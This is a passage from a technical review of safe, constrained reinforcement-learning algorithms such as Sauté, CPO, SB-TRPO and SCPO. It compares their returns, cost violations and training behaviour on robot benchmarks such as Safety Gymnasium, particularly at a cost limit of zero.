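| CPO | −60.88 | 10.0 / 13.2 | 2.93 | 17.9 / 58.0 | 2.91 | 16.8 / 73.0 |
| Lagrangian | −61.15 | 6.4 / 14.9 | 2.96 | 19.2 / 55.1 | 2.91 | 16.7 / 64.1 |
| CVaR | −60.91 | 7.8 / 17.4 | 2.90 | 0.9 / 33.0 | 2.72 | 1.0 / 39.0 |
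| PID-Lagrangian | −61.17 | 5.7 / 10.9 | 2.90 | 18.2 / 59.8 | 2.91 | 13.7 / 83.0 |

On Reacher, only Sauté kept its 99th percentile cost within the budget, and it had the lowest return. CPO is the fairest comparison because none of the Lagrangian methods converged on this task. CPO's average cost was almost exactly at its limit, and its return was 0.47 higher than Sauté's. Sauté used less than half of its budget, so better training might have narrowed the gap.

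In Safety Gym, Sauté's return was 4 to 5 per cent below that of the unconstrained agent. The team had set the budget at 20, roughly the unconstrained agent's average cost, so limiting only the average to 20 ruled out very little. CPO and the two Lagrangian methods with average limits behaved much like the unconstrained agent, and at least one in ten of their episodes had a cost of 48 or more. This suggests that one trip through the unsafe region adds a cost of about 50. If so, a single trip would exceed the budget, which would explain why Sauté incurred almost no cost.

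Most Sauté episodes earned as much as those of the Lagrangian agent, but a few very cautious ones lowered the mean. The paper suggests that the policy put safety ahead of the task in those episodes. It does not show whether a safe and quick route existed from those starting positions, so the loss could come from the constraint or from poor training. With the point robot, the CVaR agent also avoided nearly all cost and earned slightly more than the unconstrained agent, which suggests that Sauté was more cautious than necessary, but with the car the CVaR agent earned less than Sauté.

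The table also shows that Sauté did not keep every episode of the car task within budget. The mean cost was 0.22. If the 99th percentile is zero, at most 1 per cent of episodes had any cost, so those episodes must have averaged at least 22.

The CVaR agent exceeded its own limit in all three tasks. The 99th percentile was above the limit each time, and the average of the worst 1 per cent of episodes is at least as high as that percentile. The results therefore show that this agent trained badly, but they are little evidence of how well a CVaR limit would approximate a strict budget if an agent met it.

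Tuning also favoured Sauté in Safety Gym, where the team searched for good settings for Sauté but left CPO and Lagrangian TRPO at their defaults. On Reacher and the double pendulum, they tuned Lagrangian TRPO instead. In Safety Gym, they also fixed the position of the unsafe region so that every layout had a safe solution.

### Hiding the remaining budget

When Sootla and colleagues hid the remaining budget $z_t$ from the agent on the double pendulum, the agent left much of the budget unused and its return fell sharply. McMahan and Zhu's proof about policies without memory predicts this safe-set loss. On the single pendulum, hiding the budget did little harm. Every episode began from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget at a given moment was nearly the same each time.

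Mhamed and Gu (2023), in *SCPO*, found a similarly mild effect with a simulated ball that is rewarded for speed and incurs a cost for each step above a speed limit. Agents with and without a record of past cost reached similar returns. The agent with the record learned faster and held a steady speed, while the other accelerated and then slowed down.

Making the budget an input also lets one policy work for several budgets. On the double pendulum, policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well on budgets of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, apart from a few violations. Training with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 controlled costs better.

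### How large to make the penalty

The team used $n = 200$ for the main double-pendulum experiments and then tried six other values with the same budget of 40.

| Penalty $n$ | Mean return | 5th percentile of return | Mean cost | 95th percentile of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.9 | 61.5 | 37.6 | 39.7 |
| 10 | 71.7 | 64.3 | 38.4 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 79.3 | 72.7 | 37.7 | 39.7 |
| 1,000 | 84.0 | 80.2 | 38.2 | 39.4 |
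| 10,000 | 79.0 | 67.2 | 38.1 | 39.5 |
| 100,000 | 76.4 | 67.2 | 37.9 | 39.5 |

Even $n = 0$ penalizes the agent for exceeding the budget, because the normal reward is positive and the agent then earns nothing for the rest of the episode. When the reward stayed unchanged after the agent exceeded the budget, the agent behaved as if it had no constraint. Raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high cost. At $n = 10{,}000$ and above, new outliers appeared in both return and cost. The paper attributes them to numerical problems, since normal rewards lie between 0 and 1.

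The mean return at $n = 10$ is 15 per cent below that at $n = 1{,}000$, although the paper calls these differences small. That gap is larger than any between Sauté and the unconstrained agent in Safety Gym. Average safety cost hardly changes with $n$, so most of the variation in return seems to come from how well the agent trains. The designer also faces a conflict, because rare hazards call for a huge penalty but training works best with a moderate one.

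Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee for every episode can be too restrictive in some applications, and they leave the choice to the designer. Their method also does nothing to prevent violations during training.

### A penalty that grows with the violation

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) criticise Sauté's flat penalty in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*. The agent receives the same $-n$ per step whether it exceeds the budget by 1 or by 100, so it gets little guidance on how to make a bad violation smaller. They also cite a proof that dynamic programming, the step-by-step calculation behind most reinforcement learning, cannot optimise a pure yes-or-no objective in discounted problems without a final step. This second objection applies to the exact goal of never overspending, but not to Sauté with a finite $n$, which is an ordinary decision problem that dynamic programming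 can solve.

Their own agent, UCP, also sees the remaining budget, but its constraint concerns the amount by which the total cost $C$ exceeds a budget $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - b,\, 0)\big] \le 0$$

Since the excess is never negative, this is in theory the same constraint as Sauté's. During training, UCP allows a tiny average excess, because otherwise its Lagrange multiplier could rise but never fall. On the CarGoal1 task with a budget of 5, the return was 26.8 with no tolerance and 31.2 with a tolerance of 0.0001.

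Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested Sauté on 22 tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25. In the 16 navigation tasks, Sauté with PPO had a lower mean return than Lagrangian PPO in 15 and the same in one. On PointGoal1, both had an average cost of 21.1, but Sauté's mean return was 6.2 and Lagrangian PPO's was 16.0. Sauté did not reliably keep to the limit either, as its average cost was above 25 in six of the navigation tasks. It did better in the six tasks that penalise excessive speed, where its average cost stayed below 25 and its mean return was higher than Lagrangian PPO's in two.

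Ending the episode when the budget runs out is a simpler alternative. With PPO, this method had a higher mean return than Sauté in 13 of the 16 navigation tasks, but a lower one in all six speed tasks.

Lowering Sauté's budget from 25 to 5 reduced its average cost in every task, but the average still exceeded 5 in all 16 navigation tasks. In Walker2d, one of the speed tasks, the lower budget raised the mean return from 2,065 to 3,023. A larger budget cannot lower the best achievable return, so the lower return at 25 must come from poor training.

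Comparing two versions of UCP gives a cleaner estimate of how much the stricter constraint reduces performance. Both use the same learning method, take the remaining budget as an input and train for a limit of 25, but one limits the average cost and the other limits the excess.

| Task | Return, average limit | Episodes above 25 | Return, excess limit | Episodes above 25 | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
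| CarCircle2 | 17.6 | 7.5% | 17.5 | 0.3% | 1% |
| PointGoal1 | 27.4 | 37.3% | 23.3 | 0.9% | 15% |
| CarGoal1 | 36.8 | 32.6% | 30.1 | 0.7% | 18% |
| CarGoal2 | 22.5 | 45.9% | 10.4 | 3.9% | 54% |
| PointButton2 | 15.9 | 41.7% | 4.9 | 4.1% | 69% |

The loss depends heavily on the task, and these figures probably overstate how much of it the excess limit requires. Agents with that limit used only 2 to 7 of the 25 units allowed on average, and agents with the average limit slightly exceeded theirs in the last two tasks. Training UCP on randomly chosen budgets raised its CarGoal1 return to 33.3, but 9.4 per cent of episodes then exceeded the limit.

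On PointGoal1, the version with the excess limit achieved almost four times Sauté's return while exceeding the budget in fewer than 1% of episodes. The budget therefore cannot explain most of Sauté's low return. The form of the penalty may not explain it either, because UCP also uses a different base algorithm and predicts the whole distribution of future costs. Even a version of UCP that had an average limit and could not observe the budget achieved a return of 28.5 on this task, compared with 16.0 for Lagrangian PPO.

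### A bounded penalty for long-run averages

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, adapt Sauté's idea to a task that never ends. Their extra state variable $z$ records how far the agent has fallen behind an average constraint, and it can go down again when the agent behaves more safely than required. At each step the agent loses $\Phi(z_{t+1}) - \Phi(z_t)$ from its reward, where

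$$\Phi(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & z \le 0 \\ \Lambda z^2/(2W) & 0 < z \le W \\ \Lambda (z - W/2) & z > W \end{cases}$$

and $\Lambda$ and $W$ are positive constants. The slope of $\Phi$ never exceeds $\Lambda$, so the penalty for a single step stays bounded however large the accumulated violation becomes. The penalties also cancel when the agent recovers, and over a whole run they add up to $\Phi$ at the final value of $z$.

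For problems with finitely many states, Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total regret and total violation after $T$ steps are at most of order $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average violation per step shrinks towards zero. This guarantee is weaker than Sauté's because safe periods can offset unsafe ones. The proof also requires a policy that satisfies the constraint by a known margin, which again rules out a cost limit of zero.

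## Safety Gymnasium with the cost limit set to zero

Algorithms can still run with a cost limit of zero even where the proofs behind them no longer apply. Wagner and colleagues tested ten existing algorithms at this limit on Safety Gymnasium, the most widely used benchmark for constrained learning with simulated robots. They compared them with SB-TRPO, which they designed for a limit of zero.

### Robots, tasks and the usual limit of 25

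In five of the study's seven tasks, a robot navigates using lidar to sense its surroundings. The robot is either Point, which can turn and drive forwards or backwards, or Car, which steers with two independently driven wheels. In Circle, the robot earns the most reward by circling fast along the outer edge of an area, and it incurs a cost when it leaves the permitted zone. In Push, it has to move a box to a goal past hazards and pillars. In Goal, it has to reach a goal past hazards and vases. The study uses level 2 of each of these tasks, which has the most hazards. In the other two tasks, the robots Swimmer and the one-legged Hopper earn reward for moving forward and incur a cost whenever they exceed a speed limit.

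The Goal task also rewards the robot for progress towards the goal and deducts reward when it moves away, so returns can be negative. Researchers usually set the cost limit at 25. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and each step in contact with a hazard adds 1 to the cost, this limit allows the robot to touch hazards in 2.5 per cent of its steps on average.

When the cost limit is zero, average cost is a poor summary because it does not show how many episodes had no violations. Wagner and colleagues therefore also report the safety probability, which is the share of episodes without a violation, and the safe reward, which is the average return over all episodes when those with a violation count as zero. Dividing the safe reward by the safety probability gives the average return of the violation-free episodes.

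### Returns at a limit of zero

Each algorithm trained for 20 million steps with five random seeds, and the results come from the last 50 training episodes. The ten existing algorithms used a public library's default settings, except for the cost limit. The team chose SB-TRPO's one new setting after a small search. The table gives safe reward, with safety probability in brackets, for SB-TRPO and three of the ten. FOCOPS is related to CPO but has a simpler update.

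| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5 (99%) | 0.96 (99%) | 11 (81%) | 8.1 (96%) |
| Point Push | 0.33 (79%) | −1.2 (77%) | −0.49 (78%) | −0.20 (66%) |
| Car Push | 0.38 (71%) | −1.3 (93%) | −0.19 (89%) | 0.05 (72%) |
| Point Goal | 1.6 (68%) | −1.3 (86%) | 0.09 (79%) | 2.2 (34%) |
| Car Goal | 1.4 (66%) | −0.73 (82%) | 0.23 (75%) | 1.6 (27%) |
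| Hopper Velocity | 860 (100%) | 880 (100%) | 72 (60%) | 970 (100%) |
| Swimmer Velocity | 48 (98%) | −3.8 (99%) | 1.3 (33%) | 15 (88%) |

Car Circle gives the clearest comparison. CPO and SB-TRPO both avoided violations in 99 per cent of episodes, and SB-TRPO had the lower average cost (0.28 against 0.98). Yet SB-TRPO earned a reward of 7.5, while CPO earned 0.96. The constraint cannot explain this gap, so most of CPO's shortfall comes from training. Videos of the CPO agent show it driving back and forth near the centre of the circle.

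SB-TRPO probably lost return in training too. TRPO-Lagrangian's violation-free episodes on Car Circle averaged a return of $11/0.81 \approx 13.6$, almost twice SB-TRPO's. Circle tests whether the robot stays inside a boundary, so a lucky arrangement of obstacles probably contributed little to these episodes.

On Point Goal, CPO was safer than SB-TRPO, but its reward was −1.3. A robot that never moved would get a reward of about zero and would presumably touch nothing, so CPO did worse than standing still on both reward and safety. SB-TRPO's reward was 1.6, but nearly a third of its episodes had violations. Its average cost was 18, above even an average limit of 15, so the episodes with violations had an average cost of about 56.

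The same problem affects all the Push and Goal tasks. On each of them, all eleven algorithms had violations in at least 7 per cent of episodes. Nobody has trained an agent that satisfies the constraint, so we can't tell from the scores how much reward an agent must lose to satisfy it. FOCOPS's violation-free episodes on Point Goal averaged about 6.5, but this is not a reliable estimate of what a safe agent could score, because they make up only a third of its episodes and are probably the ones in which few hazards stood between the robot and its goals.

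CPO sometimes succeeds at a limit of zero. On Hopper Velocity, it earned a reward of 880 without any violations, and SB-TRPO's 860 is indistinguishable from that, given a standard deviation of 378 across seeds. On Swimmer Velocity, an algorithm called P3O had a safe reward of 94, about twice SB-TRPO's, although only 88 per cent of its episodes were free of violations.

### CPO's recovery phase

CPO limits each update to a trust region, the set of policies whose action probabilities are close to those of the current policy. If any policies in this region meet the cost limit, CPO picks the one with the highest return among those that do. If none do, it enters a recovery phase and picks the region's lowest-cost policy, regardless of return.

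With a limit of 25, CPO leaves recovery and goes back to improving the return as soon as the average cost can fall to 25. If the limit is zero, it stays in recovery until it can reach a policy with no violations, which may never happen.

CPO gets stuck this way in Wagner and colleagues' two-state example. The best policy there enters the second state and takes its safe, rewarding action instead of its dangerous one. Suppose again that the initial policy enters the second state with probability 0.3 and then takes the dangerous action half the time.

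1. The current policy can incur a cost, and so can every policy in the trust region. CPO measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if a new policy gives zero probability to an action that the old one sometimes took. One update can make the dangerous action rarer but cannot eliminate it.
2. CPO is therefore in its recovery phase and looks for the policy with the lowest cost.
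3. Imagine that this policy entered the second state more often than before. Another policy could behave identically in the second state but keep the old probability of entering. It would face the danger less often, so its cost would be lower, and it would also be closer to the current policy.
4. The policy with the lowest cost therefore never enters more often than the current one, and the same reasoning applies at every later update.

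The probability of entering never exceeds 0.3, even after the dangerous action has become extremely rare. With any positive limit, recovery would end once the cost fell far enough, and CPO could then raise the probability of entering.

The team measured the angle between each policy update and the direction that raises return fastest, and found signs of the same behaviour in the experiments. To a first approximation, an update at 90 degrees leaves the return unchanged, and a larger angle lowers it. For CPO and C-TRPO, a variant with its own recovery phase, the angles were mostly around 90 degrees or more. For SB-TRPO on Car Circle, the angles were mostly between 60 and 70 degrees.

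### Multipliers that can only rise

Lagrangian methods have no recovery phase, but a limit of zero disrupts them in another way. They adjust the multiplier $\lambda$ after measuring the current average cost $\hat J_c$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_c - d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive step size. With $d = 25$, the multiplier rises while the average cost is above 25 and falls while it is below. With $d = 0$, the term in brackets is never negative, so the multiplier can rise or stay where it is but cannot fall. An untrained robot hits many hazards, and the multiplier that builds up during this period remains in force after the robot has learned to avoid them.

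Wagner and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value. A low one permits violations for a long time, while a high one can make the agent permanently too cautious. Once $\lambda$ exceeds the slope of the best-return curve $V(d)$ at zero, the best violation-free policy maximises return minus $\lambda$ times cost, so raising $\lambda$ further does not change which policy is best. The return lost with a large $\lambda$ is therefore training loss, which occurs because noisy estimates of cost outweigh the reward during training. UCP avoids this difficulty by letting the average cost exceed the limit very slightly.

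Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) point out in *SGPC* that when a multiplier falls, the reward can dominate again, so the policy can drift back across the limit and oscillate around it. They add a second multiplier that never falls. During training, the algorithm tries small random changes to the robot's action and looks for one that reduces the predicted excess over the limit. The second multiplier weights a penalty on the distance between the original action and the changed one. This penalty disappears when the algorithm finds no worthwhile change, so a large multiplier does no harm once the policy is safe. At a limit of 25, their agents had lower average costs than ordinary Lagrangian agents on most tasks, often with similar returns.

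### Asking for part of the possible safety gain

SB-TRPO, short for Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation, changes what each update must achieve. Let $c_k^*$ be the lowest cost of any policy in the trust region around the current policy $\pi_k$. The algorithm picks the policy in the region with the highest return, subject to

$$J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi_k) - \beta\,\big(J_c(\pi_k) - c_k^*\big)$$

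The safety bias $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the largest possible cost reduction that each update must achieve. If the current average cost is 8 and the best single update could lower it to 4, then with $\beta = 0.75$ the new cost must be at most 5. The algorithm then optimizes return among the policies that meet this requirement. With $\beta = 1$, the update must achieve the full reduction, and the algorithm is equivalent to CPO, including its recovery phase. In the two-state example, any smaller $\beta$ allows an update to make the dangerous action rarer without reducing how often the agent enters the second state.

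Finding this policy exactly takes too much computation for a neural network, so the algorithm approximates it by combining two steps, one that raises return as fast as possible and one that lowers cost as fast as possible. It gives the cost step only enough weight to achieve the required reduction in cost.

Wagner and colleagues prove that the exact version of SB-TRPO converges to the lowest possible cost for every $\beta$ above 0. If $\beta$ is also below 1, the return converges to the best that any policy with this lowest cost can earn. In terms of the three losses, SB-TRPO would then eventually have no safe-set loss and no training loss. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and an exact solution of every update, and it does not give the number of updates needed to converge. A second theorem covers the approximate version, but only for sufficiently small steps and exact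 gradients. It guarantees that the return does not fall unless the step that lowers cost fastest also reduces the return.

The experiments were far from the limit that the first theorem describes. In theory, the final policy should be equally good for every $\beta$ below 1, but in the experiments, raising $\beta$ from 0.6 to 0.9 increased safety and reduced return along a nearly straight line. The choice of estimator also mattered. On Point Goal with $\beta = 0.75$, a version that estimated future reward and cost with a neural network had a safe reward of 5.0 and a safety probability of 51 per cent, compared with 1.6 and 68 per cent for the main version. On Point Button, another navigation task, return and safety both kept improving when SB-TRPO trained for more than twice as long.

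Progress is slow partly because costs are sparse. In Push and Goal, a near miss incurs no cost, so the algorithm learns about danger only from contact. Each update uses 20,000 steps, or about 20 episodes. If 5 per cent of episodes contain a violation, a batch of 20 has none about 36 per cent of the time. Without a violation in the batch, the main version of SB-TRPO has no cost to reduce, so it updates the policy only to increase reward. This may be why policies on Car Circle sometimes reached almost zero cost and then began violating the boundary again, although Wagner and colleagues attribute the relapses to an update rule that ignores how close a safe policy is to the edge of the safe region. They recommend combining SB-TRPO with safeguards at deployment. One option is a safety filter, which *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tests on the same benchmark.

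### Raising the limit to 15

The team also ran four of the existing algorithms with a cost limit of 15, using the same measures of success. RCPO is another Lagrangian method. The table again shows safe reward, with safety probability in brackets.

| Algorithm | Car Circle, limit 0 | Car Circle, limit 15 | Point Goal, limit 0 | Point Goal, limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 11 (81%) | 6.8 (44%) | 0.09 (79%) | −0.18 (82%) |
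| RCPO | 10 (90%) | 9.4 (61%) | −0.01 (85%) | 1.0 (71%) |
| CPO | 0.96 (99%) | 8.3 (54%) | −1.3 (86%) | 0.29 (69%) |
| C-TRPO | 0.54 (97%) | 11 (69%) | −2.2 (88%) | 1.2 (66%) |

The two algorithms with a recovery phase gained the most, as expected from the two-state example. On Car Circle, CPO's safe reward rose almost ninefold even though nearly half of its episodes counted as zero. Its violation-free episodes averaged a reward of about 15, compared with about 1 at a limit of zero. Wagner and colleagues write that on the easier tasks the higher limit reduced safety without substantially improving rewards. On Car Circle, this is true of the two Lagrangian methods but not of CPO or C-TRPO.

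On Swimmer Velocity, almost every episode contained a violation at the higher cost limit. All four safety probabilities fell below 1 per cent, from between 33 and 99 per cent at a limit of zero. An agent that is allowed to exceed the speed limit for about 15 steps per episode has an incentive to do so in every episode.

Wagner and colleagues argue that a positive limit confuses the safety requirement with a setting that helps the algorithm learn. They estimate that learning needs an average cost of about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 on Point Push and well below 1 on the Circle and speed tasks, so no single limit suits them all. They are right about the requirement, since no collision is acceptable for a robot that must never hit anyone. The higher limit still worked fairly well as a training aid on Point Goal, where RCPO earned a return of 1.0 with 71 per cent of episodes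 free of violations. That is close to SB-TRPO's 1.6 and 68 per cent, given standard deviations of 0.5 for both returns. SB-TRPO also needs a tuned setting, although $\beta = 0.75$ worked reasonably well on all seven tasks.

### How much tighter limits cost elsewhere

Other experiments have lowered the limit, but not to zero. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark that runs similar tasks on graphics processors, at up to 180 times the peak speed of Safety Gymnasium. They trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the return by much more than raising it to 35 increased it. This pattern matches the concave shape of the best-return curve $V(d)$. If trained agents follow the curve, the return should fall fastest as the limit approaches zero.

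A trained agent's return can fall by more than a tighter cost limit requires, as Liu and colleagues' results on the easier level 1 of Point Goal show. They lowered the limit from 25 to 5 for several algorithms, including TD3-PID and SAC-PID, which adjust the Lagrange multiplier in the same way but use different base algorithms, TD3 and SAC. TD3-PID's return fell only from 23.9 to 22.8, while SAC-PID's fell from 26.2 to 11.4. TD3-PID's average cost at the lower limit was 3.4, so a return of at least 22.8 was possible within the constraint. SAC-PID achieved no more than half of the possible return because it trained poorly. Its standard deviation of 13.7 suggests that some of its five seeds failed completely.

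In Tomilin and colleagues' Humanoid Height task, a simulated human has to move forward under a low ceiling. On the easiest level, ordinary PPO, which ignores costs, earned a reward of 5,230 at an average cost of 20. This was within the limit of 25, so the constraint required no loss of reward. PPO-Lagrangian earned only 2,793 with the same limit, so training accounts for the entire 47 per cent difference.

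In their version of Point Push, a setting unrelated to safety had a large effect on return. PPO's clipping parameter restricts how far one update may change the policy. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's return from 25 to 81, while the average cost stayed at about 25. Unconstrained PPO with the original clipping earned 64.5 at a cost of 228. The constrained agent with the lower setting therefore outperformed the unconstrained one, which is possible only if the unconstrained agent had also trained badly. Wagner and colleagues left the existing algorithms at their default settings, so part of the training loss in their study may also come from settings unrelated to the limit.

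The number of seeds also limits what such comparisons can show. Tomilin and colleagues found that with five seeds, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 22 per cent either side of the mean across the easiest level of all eight tasks in their benchmark. On the hardest tasks, it still extends about 30 per cent either side with 20 seeds.

On the speed tasks, a rough calculation suggests that lowering the cost limit from 25 to zero need only reduce the return slightly. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained an unconstrained agent on HalfCheetah, a running robot. It earned a return of 8,654 and broke the speed limit in nearly all of its 1,000 steps. They also list the best published result for a cost limit of 25, a return of 3,337 at an average cost of 1.1. Speeding thus adds about 5.3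 to the return per step. If the robot could collect this extra reward in 25 steps, it would gain about 133, or 4 per cent. A complete ban on speeding should therefore reduce the return by only about 4 per cent compared with a cost limit of 25, though that limit already removes most of the unconstrained return.

The results for Humanoid, another running robot, agree with this estimate. One of Liu and colleagues' agents had an average cost of 0.0 over 500 test episodes and a return of 6,006. The highest return among the seven methods compared was 6,085, from an agent whose average cost of 28.6 was above the limit. A similar estimate isn't possible for Goal or Push, because a few steps through a hazard might allow a much shorter route.

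### Per-step safety on a benchmark that adds up costs

Safety Gymnasium's usual test adds up the costs of an episode and compares their average with 25. An algorithm that discourages violations at each step can do badly on this test even when it works as its designers intended. Milosevic and colleagues examine the mismatch with a method that never adds up costs. Each step has a continuation probability

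$$\alpha(s,a) = e^{-\lambda c(s,a)}$$

where $\lambda$ is a fixed or scheduled strength, not a Lagrange multiplier. A step without a violation has $\alpha = 1$. A violation lowers $\alpha$, and the algorithm multiplies the reward for that step and all later rewards by it. In training, the agent therefore behaves as if each violation might end the episode, although the simulation continues.

In the main runs on this benchmark, the team raised $\lambda$ steadily from 0 to 0.9 over the first half of training and then kept it there. With $\lambda = 0.9$, one violation of cost 1 reduces the weight of later rewards to 41 per cent, and five reduce it to about 1 per cent. Another 300 violations then barely change the agent's objective, but each still adds its full cost to the benchmark's total. Milosevic and colleagues prove that the average continuation probability can stay the same while the total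 cost grows without bound, even with two states and two actions.

The two measures agree exactly if the cost accumulated up to a random moment follows an exponential distribution. To see where this roughly holds, the team examined an unconstrained agent on each of eight tasks. Ant and HalfCheetah, both speed tasks, came closest, and the team's method did well on them. After a million steps on Ant, one version of the method earned a reward of 2,779 at an average cost of 0.4. CPO, which typically needs more steps to learn, earned 1,522 at a cost of 20.

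CarButton, a navigation task, was the clearest mismatch. The same version of the method earned a return of 0.1 at an average cost of 311. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.005, the agent earned 11.3 but largely ignored the constraint, at a cost of 232. With $\lambda = 0.1$, both return and cost were zero. The mismatch is probably not the only cause of these poor results, because other methods also do poorly on CarButton. The best published result the team lists for it, after 10 million steps, is a return of 0.1 at a cost of 11.9.

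With a limit of zero, the two criteria would coincide, because the continuation probability is 1 at every step exactly when no step has a cost, that is, when the total cost is zero. However, Milosevic and colleagues' method requires only that the average continuation probability meet a minimum set below 1, so it does not enforce zero cost. They state that it gives no guarantee for individual states or actions.

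## State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization against average-cost methods

An algorithm that sums costs can still enforce a constraint on individual steps if the worst cost in an episode is written as a sum. Zhao and colleagues based State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (SCPO) on this idea in 2023 and published the final version in a journal in 2024.

### Turning the worst cost into a sum

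SCPO adds the highest cost so far, $M_t$, to the agent's state. Each step then counts only for the amount by which it raises that record:

$$D_t = \max(c_t - M_t,\, 0)$$

For an episode with costs 0, 2, 1, 3 and 0, the calculation runs as follows.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost $c_t$ | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Highest cost before the step $M_t$ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Increment $D_t$ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

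The increments add up to 3, the worst cost of the episode, while the costs add up to 6. The agent has to observe $M_t$ because a cost of 2 adds to the sum of increments when $M_t$ is 0 but not when it is 3. This sum must be undiscounted, or it would no longer equal the worst cost.

SCPO limits the expected value of this sum to $w$. When every cost is 0 or 1, that expected value is the probability that an episode contains a violation.

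The highest single-step cost in an episode can't exceed the episode's undiscounted total cost. Any policy whose total cost averages at most 0.1 therefore has an expected highest single-step cost of at most 0.1. SCPO's limit on the expected highest cost is looser than the same limit on the average total, except at zero, where the two are equivalent.

### What a limit on the expected worst cost permits

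A small problem in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a limit that holds only in expectation differs from a guarantee. "Peak cost" is the paper's term for the worst cost. At each step the agent can stop, which earns 4 at no cost, or continue, which earns 8 at a cost of 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, continuing forever earns 80. The paper sets the limit at 0.4 and considers policies without memory, but the best return is also easy to calculate under other constraints.

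| What must not exceed 0.4 | Best return |
|---|---|
| Worst cost, in every episode | 4 |
| Average discounted total cost | 10.1 |
| Expected worst cost, policy without memory | 25.7 |
| Expected worst cost, policy that records the worst so far | 64.8 |

If the limit applies to every episode, the agent can never continue. If it applies in expectation, an agent with SCPO's record continues at the first step with probability 0.8. Continuing again does not raise the maximum, so an agent that continues once does so forever. The expected worst cost is 0.4, but the cost exceeds 0.4 at every step in four out of five episodes. Applying the limit to every episode instead of in expectation reduces this agent's return by 60.8, from 64.8 to 4, and all of that reduction is required loss.

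Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use the problem to prove that Lagrangian methods can fail with peak costs. For policies without memory, the best multiplier gives an estimate of 64.8, but no such policy earns more than 25.7. (The proof gives the multiplier the wrong sign and then solves for a negative value, so the two errors cancel.) Recording the worst cost removes the gap in this problem because it turns the peak cost back into an ordinary sum.

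### Bounds on violation and on lost return

Like CPO, SCPO looks for the best new policy within a trust region around the current one. Let $W(\pi)$ be the expected worst cost of policy $\pi$. The paper bounds it for a new policy $\pi'$ by

$$W(\pi') \le W(\pi) + \mathbb{E}[A_D] + 2(H+1)\,\epsilon_D\sqrt{\delta/2}$$

The term $\mathbb{E}[A_D]$ estimates how much the new policy's actions change the worst cost, using states that the old policy visits. The last term accounts for the new policy visiting different states, and it grows with the size $\delta$ of the trust region, the episode length $H+1$, and $\epsilon_D$, the largest average change at any state. SCPO accepts only policies for which the right-hand side is at most $w$, so in theory every update satisfies the limit in expectation.

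With $w = 0$, the limit in the robot experiments, this guarantee almost never applies because it requires a nearby policy that never causes a violation. When there is no such policy, SCPO falls back on an update that only reduces cost, as CPO does.

A second bound says that one update can lower the return by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest average advantage in reward at any state. (The theorem behind it actually gives $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the denominator.) With the experimental settings $\delta = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the printed version equals about $20\epsilon$. Returns in the experiments were around 2.6, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.13 would already permit the loss of the entire return in one update. The bound also compares each policy with its predecessor, and so gives no information about how much return the constraint requires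 an agent to give up.

### Fourteen robot tasks

Zhao and colleagues tested SCPO in an extended version of Safety Gym, where a robot has to reach a goal among obstacles. The robots included a point, a three-link swimmer, a drone, a four-legged ant and a two-legged walker. Hazards are areas the robot can enter, and the cost equals how deep inside it is. Touching a pillar adds a cost of 1 per step.

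The baselines were unconstrained TRPO and seven safe methods, all with a cost limit of zero and, where applicable, the same kind of trust region. The table gives the return followed by the average total cost per episode for the tasks with eight obstacles. TRPO-FAC is a version of Feasible Actor-Critic.

| Task | TRPO | CPO | TRPO-FAC | SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, hazards | 2.58 / 0.54 | 2.64 / 0.29 | 2.66 / 0.48 | 2.58 / 0.14 |
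| Point, pillars | 2.61 / 3.48 | 2.64 / 0.57 | 2.57 / 0.43 | 2.42 / 0.26 |
| Swimmer, hazards | 2.63 / 0.48 | 2.63 / 0.42 | 2.60 / 0.56 | 2.56 / 0.15 |
| Drone, hazards | 2.42 / 0.46 | 2.42 / 0.69 | 2.46 / 0.11 | 2.38 / 0.05 |
| Ant, hazards | 2.62 / 0.19 | 2.61 / 0.13 | 2.62 / 0.10 | 2.59 / 0.03 |
| Walker, hazards | 2.65 / 0.33 | 2.62 / 0.18 | 2.59 / 0.13 | 2.58 / 0.05 |

SCPO had a lower total cost than CPO in all 14 tasks in the paper's tables, averaging 0.08 against 0.31. Its return was lower than CPO's in ten tasks and 1.3 per cent lower on average. The paper says SCPO achieves this safety without sacrificing reward. With only two random seeds per result, a 1.3 per cent difference is too small to contradict that.

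The tasks could hardly have shown a sacrifice, however. At each step the robot earns the distance it has moved closer to the goal, plus 1 on arrival, when the episode ends. Without discounting, these distances add up to the starting distance minus the final one. A robot that makes a long detour around every hazard therefore earns the same as one that drives straight through, provided it arrives within 1,000 steps. This explains why nearly all the returns are so close together.

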